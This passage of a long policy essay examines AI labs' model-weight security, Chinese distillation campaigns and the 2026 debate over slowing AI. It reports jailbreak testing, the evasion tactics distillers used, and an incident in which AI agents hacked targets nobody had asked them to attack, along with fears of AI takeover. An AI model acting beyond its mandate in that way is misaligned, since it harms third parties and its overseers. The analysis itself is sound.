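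Amodei's forecast may have been too early, and each year it was off by would make the plan to add protection later more reasonable. But he could hardly rely on that defence, since he used the same dates, 2026 or 2027, to argue for urgent export controls. He would have been asking Washington to prepare for those dates while his company prepared for later ones.

To avoid this difficulty, RAND had advised companies that have to climb several security levels within a few years to identify the advanced measures that take longest and start on them while still completing the simpler ones. Anthropic was doing some of this. It described its limits on outgoing data as a step towards keeping weights on a network with no outside connection, and its deputy head of security contributed to the SL5 draft. It disclosed nothing comparable about secure buildings or new hardware, which take the longest.

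As a stopgap, Nevo also proposed that the government build small secure sites able to run a finished model but not to train one. Companies could move a model there if they discovered after training that it was critical to protect. With such a site, Anthropic could have added strong protection after training. It would still have needed to keep the weights safe during training and until the move, and someone would have had to build the site first.

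### A thief who is already inside

The plan to add protection later also assumes that no intruders are already in the network when the stronger protection arrives. RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. If Chinese hackers got into Anthropic's network in 2025, when it wasn't planning to keep them out, they could wait there for a model worth stealing instead of taking Opus 4 and risking discovery.

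Some invented numbers show how serious this could be. If spies break in at random, once every two years on average, and each stays hidden for an average of two years, then on average one intruder is inside at any time. The chance that at least one is there on the day the decisive model is finished is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

Suppose that, a year before that day, the company closes every way into its network. If it gets no better at finding the intruders already inside, the chance falls only to about 45%. If it also starts finding them after three months on average, the chance falls to about 2%. Both figures assume that a hidden intruder is equally likely to be caught in any month. Keeping new intruders out is therefore not enough, and the company also has to search its network for existing ones long before the important model arrives.

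ASL-3 included some of what such a search needs. Anthropic had planned to set traps, including fake model weights that only an intruder would open, and to check its premises for listening devices. Its activation report confirms that it used traps and monitored access to the weights. An intruder who got into an employee's laptop would also still have to get past the approval rule and the limit on outgoing data to steal the weights.

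A company could leave many intruders behind by moving its best models to a new, isolated network, as the SL5 drafters propose. But its employees would move too, and one whom China had recruited in 2025 could work on the new network. That employee could also pass on algorithmic insights without touching the weights. Anthropic matches its security to each model's abilities, but a spy who learned a training method in 2025 would already know part of how to build the model that Anthropic planned to protect in 2027.

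## OpenAI's security measures in 2025 and the reply that outsiders cannot see them

Anthropic published a list of the attackers it did not plan to stop, so outsiders could compare its security with the arguments in Amodei's essays. OpenAI published no such list in 2025, so Altman's defenders can reply that critics are judging defences they can't see.

### What Altman said about China in 2025

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified at a Senate hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he said he wanted an American-led AI built on democratic values to prevail over "an authoritarian one". He repeated that "infrastructure is destiny" and cited Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project. He didn't name China or mention model weights or theft, though he had put security first among his requests in July 2024.

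Altman was more direct when Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked how far ahead of China the US was. He answered that it was hard to say, but "not a huge amount of time", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. He also opposed several proposals for new rules (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). He said that making companies vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", and he didn't think the industry needed NIST to set AI standards, though he said they might help. The question was about AI standards in general, but he could have made an exception for security standards, which Anthropic had asked NIST for two months earlier.

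In 2024, Altman used the rivalry with China mainly to ask for construction. In May 2025, at a hearing about beating China, he also asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". The first step of the critics' argument, that he used the race to justify speed, is therefore stronger for 2025 than for 2024.

Later that year OpenAI released its first open-weight models since 2019. According to The Standard, Altman said that without them the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. He was also "worried about China" and doubted that export controls would hold it back, because people might build their own chip factories or find workarounds. If he expects China to get around a shortage of chips, he can't rely on Amodei's reply that chips matter more than weights.

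His timetable is easier to defend than Amodei's. He told the Senate he was confident that AGI would arrive during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. By RAND's five-year estimate, a company that began work on the strongest protections in mid-2024 would finish in mid-2029, so it might be nearly ready when the term ends. It is much harder to find out whether OpenAI had started.

### The rules for "High" models

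OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated on 15 April, sets out the security rules for its most capable models. The rules are meant to prevent "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives someone with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat.

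Any High model requires the same security controls, and OpenAI has to apply them while it is still developing the model. They include:

- several layers of defence, including encryption, divided networks and physical security at data centres
- access to systems only for staff whose jobs require it, with regular reviews
- approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure
- staff on call at all hours to respond to intrusions
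- simulated attacks, and regular checks by outside auditors

OpenAI wrote that its practices protect against "external and internal adversaries". It didn't name a state or a RAND security level, or distinguish criminals from intelligence services. It required certain activities rather than a result, so a company could do all of them and still be unable to stop a routine Chinese operation. The established standards it cited, such as ISO 27001 and the US government's rules for cloud services, cover information security in general, and OpenAI described standards specific to AI as "nascent".

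The rules on self-improvement matter most for the China-race argument. OpenAI rates a model High if it is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It rates a model Critical if it can fully automate AI research, and one sign of that would be several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI had not yet specified adequate security for a Critical model, and it promised to halt development of any such model until it had. A model that tripled the pace of research could fall short of Critical and stay under the High controls, even though a Chinese laboratory with enough chips would gain a great deal by stealing it.

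On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first OpenAI product classified as High (Fortune, 2025), and so the first to which the company applied the High rules. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence the model crossed the biology threshold and was treating it as High as a precaution. It did the same for gpt-5-thinking, part of the GPT-5 system it released in August.

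The system card's two short paragraphs on protecting the weights list access control, hardened infrastructure, monitoring, limits on outgoing data, and teams that look for intruders and disloyal staff. OpenAI had used nearly the same words a month earlier in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). OpenAI did not say which class of attacker these measures were meant to stop, and it gave no test results or date for stronger protection.

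OpenAI was far more open about jailbreaks in the same document. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates submitted 179 attempts to get dangerous biological information, and 16 of those exceeded the company's risk thresholds. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI then fixed. The emphasis on jailbreaks makes sense for bioweapons, because OpenAI expected attackers to question the model persistently rather than steal it, but these results don't help anyone judge whether China could take the weights.

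### What changed inside the company

Some of what OpenAI left out of these documents reached the press. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had overhauled its security to guard against spying. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises the changes. Under a practice called "tenting", only staff admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. Internal systems had no internet access by default, and some had no connection to outside networks. Staff needed fingerprint scans to enter sensitive labs. OpenAI also vetted staff more strictly.

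The security work had begun in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, and a person close to the security team said the episode had made the company "much more rigorous". OpenAI denied that it was responding to any particular breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

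Fingerprint scanners and information tenting, which limits knowledge of a project to approved staff, don't prevent distillation. DeepSeek seems to have alarmed OpenAI about Chinese copying in general, and the company then tightened its defences against other kinds of theft. Some of the measures were also older than the coverage implied. OpenAI had already used tenting for its o1 model in 2024, and in June of that year it had described blocking most outgoing traffic from its research network.

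Tenting still addressed a real weakness that the 2023 break-in had exposed. By July 2025 OpenAI had apparently put much of it in place, which hindered its research somewhat. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", though access later became more flexible.

OpenAI slowed its own researchers to protect its secrets, which is fairly good evidence that it took theft seriously. It is weaker evidence that Altman believed the China-race argument, because OpenAI would also want to keep its methods from Google and Anthropic.

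### Why a company might keep quiet

The episode also supports Altman's defenders. OpenAI had been tightening its security for months, and outsiders learned most of the details from leaks. A critic who relied on the company's publications that spring would have underestimated its defences.

Companies have good reasons for such secrecy. An intruder who knows which connections a company monitors can try to avoid them, and a spy can target employees for bribery after learning who can approve access to the weights. Most companies with valuable assets to protect would withhold such information. OpenAI wrote in June that it was "holding back sensitive details" that could help people get around its safeguards.

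But a company with poor defences has at least as much reason to keep quiet. Secrecy can explain why OpenAI published so little, but it can't support a claim that the company was secure. To judge its security, outsiders need evidence that doesn't depend on what OpenAI chose to publish.

### Gladstone AI's investigation

The most alarming evidence came from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI and security. Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent 12 months interviewing more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, former government hackers, data centre builders and staff at leading AI companies. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers to look for weaknesses. The Harrises removed many details from the public version of the report.

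They concluded that all the leading American labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that Chinese Communist Party spies had got in. Until the labs were secure, they wrote, "there is no lead for us to lose". They advised assuming that China already knew all the labs' algorithmic secrets. They also described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months, though this would be sabotage rather than theft.

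Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, credits the brothers with "extraordinary inside access". They had unusual access to people, but they describe doing interviews and site visits, not inspecting any lab's network. Their claim about Chinese penetration rests largely on the judgement of former officials, including one with long experience in counterintelligence. Such officials may know of cases they can't discuss. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* also includes the brothers' account of a theft from a top American technology company's AI data centre, but names neither the company nor the thief.

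If Beijing had obtained every secret and passed it on, Chinese companies might have trailed the best American models by less than they did. But a shortage of chips could explain the gap, so the gap doesn't refute the claim. The statement that there was no lead to lose is too strong even by the brothers' own account, because they concede in a footnote that the US could stay ahead after a theft if it had more computing power for running models. That is close to Amodei's argument about chips.

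Their evidence about OpenAI comes mainly from one former researcher. He described two flaws that together would have let someone reach the weights of the company's most valuable model and copy them out. The second alone would have let any employee take weights from the servers undetected. He said that security staff and managers knew about the flaws but left them open for months, and he didn't know whether anyone had since fixed them.

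This resembles what Saunders told the Senate in 2024, and because the source is anonymous, the two accounts may not be independent. OpenAI replied that the claims "appear outdated" and that a board committee oversaw a rigorous security programme. It didn't say whether it recognised the flaws or when it had fixed them. The researcher's account is good evidence that OpenAI once had a serious weakness and was slow to repair it, but not that the weakness remained in April 2025.

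The brothers also quote a former OpenAI researcher who thought the executives understood the danger from China but didn't care. In his view, the government would at most give them "a slap on the wrist" for bad security, while they would lose power and glory if they fell behind in the race. This is close to the accusation that the executives don't believe their own argument, but he said he was only guessing.

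Their warning about new buildings is easier to test against OpenAI's plans. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that even Stargate was probably vulnerable, and that the industry could end up with dozens of sites too hard to retrofit. OpenAI had called security "a cornerstone" of projects such as Stargate in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), and promised access controls, cryptographic protection and attention to suppliers, but it didn't say which attackers the buildings should withstand. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also judged that the industry's new data centres were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

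### Thiergart's estimate

Thiergart was more precise in *Security*, her talk of 30 May 2025. She thought most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4 and some were much lower. She said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops, though RAND had advised keeping every copy on a few monitored systems.

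She was well placed to judge because she co-led the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. She also had some interest in stressing the problem her group was trying to solve. The estimate was her own, she gave no data for it, and she didn't say where OpenAI stood.

Even so, her range helps in judging OpenAI's security. If the company was among the most advanced, it was starting on SL4 and would still have been exposed to a top-priority Chinese operation. If it was typical, it was somewhere between SL2 and SL3 and should have expected even a routine state operation to succeed. The reply that outsiders cannot see OpenAI's defences would rebut the critics on top-priority operations only if those defences were better than those of any lab she had in mind. The reply is more plausible for routine operations, because a company could be one level better than outsiders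 think.

### What OpenAI could have published

OpenAI could have disclosed more without describing how its defences work. The table lists three facts that would help outsiders, and what OpenAI published about each in the 2025 documents discussed here.

| Fact | What outsiders would learn | Risk of disclosing it | What OpenAI published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class of attacker the defences should stop | Whether the company is trying to keep China out | Small, since a capable state can probe the defences itself | "External and internal adversaries" |
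| Target date for stopping states | Whether protection should arrive before the decisive models | Moderate, since it shows a thief how long he has | No date |
| An independent test and its overall result | Whether anyone outside the company has checked | Small, if the company fixes the flaws first | The name of a testing firm, SpecterOps, but no result |

Publishing the target date is the hardest to justify. If OpenAI had announced that it would be ready for state attackers in 2028, Beijing might have hurried to steal a model in 2027. OpenAI could have given the date to the government in confidence, or published a range of years. Naming the class of attacker also carries some risk, because admitting that a company can't stop states might encourage weaker states to try. But the top cyber powers would learn little from the admission, and they matter most to the China-race argument.

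OpenAI had accepted part of this reasoning in its framework. It promised to publish summaries of security findings and key measurements from its audits, though it kept the right to redact what it published about its safeguards. OpenAI also showed that a company can reveal who tests its security when it named SpecterOps in March. Readers would have learned much more from a sentence on whether the testers had reached the weights and what kind of attacker they were imitating.

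Silence about facts like these is stronger evidence against a company than silence about technical details. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a critic thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI meets some security standard. If 95% of companies that meet the standard and 97% of those that don't would hide their detection methods, then hiding them lowers the estimate only to 49%. If 60% of companies that meet the standard, but only 20% of those that don't, would name the attackers they plan for, then not naming them lowers the estimate from 50% to 33%, which is a reason for suspicion but well short of proof.

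Arnold argues that transparency can't protect a lab from spies, and he wants government-audited data centres and vetted staff for the riskiest models. He is right that a published security standard wouldn't stop them, but it would let Congress see whether a company asking for help in a race with China was trying to keep Chinese spies out.

Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI about the security of its model weights, and its list of the attackers its defences did and didn't cover had been public since March. OpenAI acknowledged in its framework that its reports on models' abilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, but it didn't publish a similar list. This doesn't mean OpenAI's defences were weaker, and it would be unfair to penalise Anthropic for its admissions while OpenAI benefited from making none. But when Altman told the Senate in May that OpenAI led the industry in transparency,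 Anthropic was already more open about how well its weights were protected.

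## Copying through model outputs: Chinese distillation campaigns and Anthropic's 2028 scenarios

A Chinese company can distill an American model by training its own model on the American model's answers. This doesn't require a break-in, so securing the weights doesn't prevent it. This kind of copying helped push OpenAI to tighten its security in 2025, and in 2026 the American companies and then the US government published detailed accusations of distillation.

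### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text, each about three-quarters of a word) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

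| Company | Some of the US models it drew on | What the agencies say it was after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, writing, tasks done as an agent |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi K3, GPT-4o for its Kimi K2 | Software engineering, mathematics, training methods |
| Alibaba | Claude 4, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image creation |
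| MiniMax | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | Step-by-step reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Coding, tasks done as an agent |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Billions of tokens of training data by mid-2026 |

The American companies restrict access from China, so the six used intermediaries. Grey-market resellers called "transfer stations" passed on their requests and made them hard to trace. Other requests went through cloud providers, or through aggregators that sell access to many companies' models and automatically obscure who is asking. The Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, their software switched to another. The Chinese companies also checked the quality of the answers in case someone was deliberately spoiling them.

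Anthropic had described much of this in February. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests to disguise it. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones appeared within hours.

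The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development and said it had made that development significantly faster and cheaper. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had taken.

"Critical core" may be too strong. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the more than ten trillion used to train a leading model. But the last stages of training, which teach a model to reason and use tools, need much less data, and good examples for them are expensive to produce. Most of the skills the agencies listed are taught in those stages, so distillation could have helped a great deal with them. The companies still had to build the underlying models themselves. Just Security also warns that outsiders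 can hardly measure how much any one campaign improved a model.

Some of the agencies' details are doubtful. They wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and other models to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

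### The Chinese replies

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded the next day, telling the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and crediting China's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the reporter.

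The commerce ministry also called the accusations groundless, but mostly defended the practice. Its spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral technique, said that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The comparison with American firms is only partly fair, because Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to use, whereas the Americans accuse them of opening fake accounts to get around a ban.

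Moonshot's case is more disputed. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, suggesting that this left too little time to train a frontier model (华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Other researchers said that evidence of distillation was lacking (Shen, 2026, in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

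Fable 5 first appeared in June, so Moonshot had at most about five weeks. That is too short to build K3 from nothing, but long enough to add Fable's answers to the last stage of training a nearly finished model. The agencies also said Moonshot had been copying older Claude models since mid-2025. They repeated the charge about Fable in September, but their section on Moonshot includes no account records or samples that would let an outsider check it.

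### What a copier gets without the weights

A company that trains its model to imitate the answers of another company's model learns mainly about the tasks it asked about. It usually sees only the final text, not the calculations behind it.

DeepSeek also went beyond imitation. According to Just Security, it in effect had Claude grade answers, then used the grades to train its own model by reinforcement learning. A model trained this way can learn to give answers that Claude would not have written but would grade highly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling is therefore a little too confident, especially as Chinese labs can combine the strengths of several American models with their own research.

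Someone who steals the weights gets much more:

| | Training on a model's answers | Having its weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result | An imitation, best at the tasks the copier asked about | An exact copy, with every ability |
| Chips needed | Enough to train a model and run it | Enough to run it |
| Models within reach | Those a company sells or lends | Any model, including unreleased ones |
| Safeguards | The developer can refuse requests or spoil the answers | The thief can train the safeguards away |
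| Developer's remedy | Close the accounts and change later models | None for the stolen copy |

Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But British and American government testers found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the weakness. This makes sense, because American companies try to make their models refuse dangerous hacking requests, which leaves a copier with fewer good answers to learn from.

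GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model released in June, doesn't fit this explanation because it lagged less at hacking than it did overall. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that it was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, and about as capable at hacking as one from February 2026.

### Anthropic's plan for a longer lead

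Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, describes two possible outcomes of the competition with China. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, and thought the US and its allies might be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted quickly.

In the good scenario, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gain in 2028. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, and the US government has time to set rules for AI and more influence over the Chinese government on safety. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind because Chinese companies have kept distilling American models and getting American chips. China puts AI to use faster in its economy and army, sells cheap and adequate models abroad, and gets its hackers into more of America's critical infrastructure.

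Anthropic attributes the narrow gap of 2026 to two workarounds, illicit access to chips and illicit access to models. It makes three requests:

1. **Tighter chip controls.** Washington should stop smuggling, close off Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, restrict chip-making equipment further and pay for more enforcement.
2. **Action against distillation.** Congress could make clear that these campaigns are illegal, and the government could help American companies share information about them.
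3. **More exports of American AI.** The administration should promote trusted American hardware and models abroad before Chinese ones take hold.

Protecting model weights from theft is not among them. The closest passage describes a benefit of the good scenario, in which better AI helps defenders make American networks and intellectual property more secure. Anthropic knew about the issue, since it had asked the White House in March 2025 for help against theft.

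Anthropic may have left theft out because its paper was about the causes of the current gap, and it had no evidence that stolen weights were one of them. Amodei also called for mandatory security a month later, so Anthropic hadn't abandoned the subject. But a plan for 2028 should also consider what China would do after losing its two workarounds. Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party already hacks major corporations and badly wants to lead in AI, which would give it strong reason to try stealing the weights next.

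### A secret model for China's army

In late July some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and critics accused Anthropic of wanting one to protect its business. Amodei denied this in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that he mainly feared authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression, whether or not they published the weights. He thought the most dangerous model might be one "trained in secret and handed only to the People's Liberation Army" and China's security ministry, for drones and surveillance.

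He again asked for chip controls and action against distillation, and this time also asked for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and whether a model behaves as intended. He didn't ask for any test of whether a company can keep its weights secure.

A stolen American model would have most of the features that worried him. China could give it only to the army and the security ministry, and the outside world might never find out. China could also steal a model sooner than it could build a secret one of its own. Amodei argued in the same statement that China could not build more powerful models than the US without American chips, and that distillation could bring it within a few months of the US but no closer. If he is right, theft is the most plausible way for the Chinese army to get a model as good as America's best.

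His worst case had China ahead of the US, whereas stolen weights would only make the two equal for a time. To get ahead, China would have to improve the stolen model or use it to build a better one, and the reply that chips matter more than weights applies here. That reply is stronger for mass surveillance, which needs many copies running at once, than for planning an operation or finding flaws in an enemy's networks. A large model won't run on a small drone, but whoever has the weights can distil it into smaller ones as often as they like, with no company watching for suspicious accounts.

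### How far behind China is

In late 2026 most estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones:

| Date | Source | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Level with an American model released six months before it |
| October 2026 | Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser | About 6 months |
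| October 2026 | Epoch AI's capability index, on Kimi K3.1 Pro | 6 months |
| November 2026 | Dan Wang, in an essay for the Hoover Institution | 6 to 9 months |

Sullivan gave his figure at a Harvard forum (The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026), and Wang's is in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The Epoch comparison comes from a comment on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026). The commenter noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro was released on 23 October with a score that an American model first exceeded on 23 April.

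Other figures are harder to compare. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. This may be consistent with the table, since a few percentage points on a test can take months to gain. The American advantage in computing power is much larger, at about seven to one according to Wang and about nine to one according to Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

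These estimates are some evidence that no theft has brought China's commercial laboratories level with the US. If Beijing had stolen the best American model and given it to Moonshot or DeepSeek, the gap should have closed suddenly. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from 2025, China is about six months behind in mid-2026 and only two months behind after stealing an American model. Just Security reports an average gap of about seven months since 2023, and the real gap has stayed close to that. K3's uneven results also suggest that it is not a stolen model under another name, because a copy would be as good at hacking as the original.

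The gap is much weaker evidence about theft by Chinese intelligence, which could keep a stolen model for its own hackers and leave the public comparisons unchanged. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* that China runs models it hasn't released, so outsiders know little about what they can do. A steady leak of algorithmic insights would also be hard to detect from the gap. Such a leak might explain why the gap is seven months rather than twelve, but so could distillation, smuggled chips and good Chinese engineering.

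### Whether leaking abilities make weight security less important

One could conclude from this that guarding the weights hardly matters. If Chinese companies can get to within six to nine months of the US by querying US models and training their own, stealing the best model on sale would gain them only that much time. A company that spent a third of its budget on SL5 would be paying a lot to prevent that.

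This argument works fairly well for the models that companies sell today. It fails for a model that a company withholds from general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, because a rival has to query a model to distil it. A system able to automate AI research could be worth more to its developer to use than to sell, so the developer might not release it for months. During that time, China could get it only by stealing the weights or the methods behind it.

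The argument also becomes weaker if Anthropic's own policies succeed, because tighter controls on chips and distillation make weight security more important. If America's lead were 12 to 24 months, one theft would gain China about two to three times as much as it would now. Chinese companies that could no longer smuggle chips or distil American models would also have fewer alternatives to theft. A shortage of chips would limit their use of a stolen model, but a spy agency would still have more reason to steal one.

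tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is relatively easy to fix. That is a good reason to deal with it first. It may also be a reason to start on weight security at the same time, since the strongest protections take years to build.

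### Selling access while warning about China

The opposite criticism is that Anthropic and OpenAI act against their stated goal in a second way. They say the US must stay ahead of China, yet they sell their best public models to millions of people, and Chinese companies learn from the answers. Anthropic calls distillation "systematic industrial espionage", but the copying happens through a product it sells. It also wants to export American AI more widely, which would give copiers more customers, resellers and foreign cloud companies to hide behind.

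In the 2028 paper, Anthropic responds that wide sales are part of the American lead, because American companies' revenue and financing pay for computing power that Chinese companies can't afford. Wang adds that this revenue attracts talented engineers, including many from China. Anthropic also argues that if American companies don't supply the rest of the world, Huawei and Alibaba will, and Beijing will gain influence over the countries that depend on them. Altman made a similar point about open models in 2025.

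The companies can also say that they are trying to keep copiers out. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of use, has strengthened its checks on the kinds of account that copiers most often abuse, and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. OpenAI has asked the government to share intelligence and help develop defences. No company can stop copying alone, because a copier that loses access to Claude can switch to GPT, Gemini or Grok.

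This is a better answer than the companies have on the theft of weights. Selling access to a model brings in money that helps fund the lead, even if some of the model's abilities are copied, whereas a stolen weight file brings the company nothing. Copying through outputs also doesn't reach unreleased models and, if Amodei is right, never produces a model as good as the original.

But Anthropic can't dismiss the leak as small. It names distillation as one of two reasons the US lead is several months when it could be 12 to 24, so by its own account, copying from its products is reducing that lead substantially. A company that believed this should be willing to lose some sales to prevent it. It could check the identity of anyone who wants to send very large numbers of requests, refuse to sell through aggregators that hide their customers, or delay wide access to its newest model. The advisory's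 suggestion to subtly alter answers to suspected copiers is riskier, because a company could mistake an honest customer for a copier and sell them worse answers without telling them.

Each of these steps would send some honest customers to a competitor, so the companies can cite competition as a reason not to take them, as they do with securing weights. The remedy is also similar. The US government could require every American AI company, and every cloud provider or aggregator that resells its models, to verify large customers. In its paper, Anthropic asks for a law against distillation and more information sharing, but not for this requirement. US courts could enforce it because it would apply to American companies, including Anthropic, whereas a law against distillation would be hard to enforce on people in China.

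## The 2026 essays on slowing down and what they require of security

In January 2026 Amodei still thought a serious slowdown was impossible. By November Anthropic had postponed training its next model, partly to protect the weights better. Throughout the year he kept the China-race argument's premise that authoritarian states must not get ahead, but he drew a different conclusion from it about how fast to develop AI.

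### From January to November

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January, calls for limited rules that governments could tighten if the evidence of danger grew. Amodei called even "substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable". He reasoned that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. Quartz reports that he also wrote that the US should "absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party.

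Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* followed in June. He wrote that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He again wanted a coalition of democracies to deny chips to its adversaries. But he also thought that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had shown that the dangers were real, and that it was time for binding rules.

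In September, Amodei called for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time. Now he thought that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting models to behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk.

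As Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He had told Schneider in 2025 that a lead could give them time for safety, but now he wanted to start using that time. He still thought a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger", because Chinese developers would take risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and because China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily.

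The US lead was too short for this plan. He wanted a year or two, but in November he wrote that US companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if they used up that whole lead, most of the time he wanted would have to come from chip controls that lengthened it or from an agreement with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, and so would probably require international coordination.

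In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei kept both halves of his position. He wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", one of his reasons against stopping altogether, and that the industry had to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answered worries about China by arguing that the US had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to hold China back. The three bills he supported for that purpose all concern chips.

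### Altman's change of position

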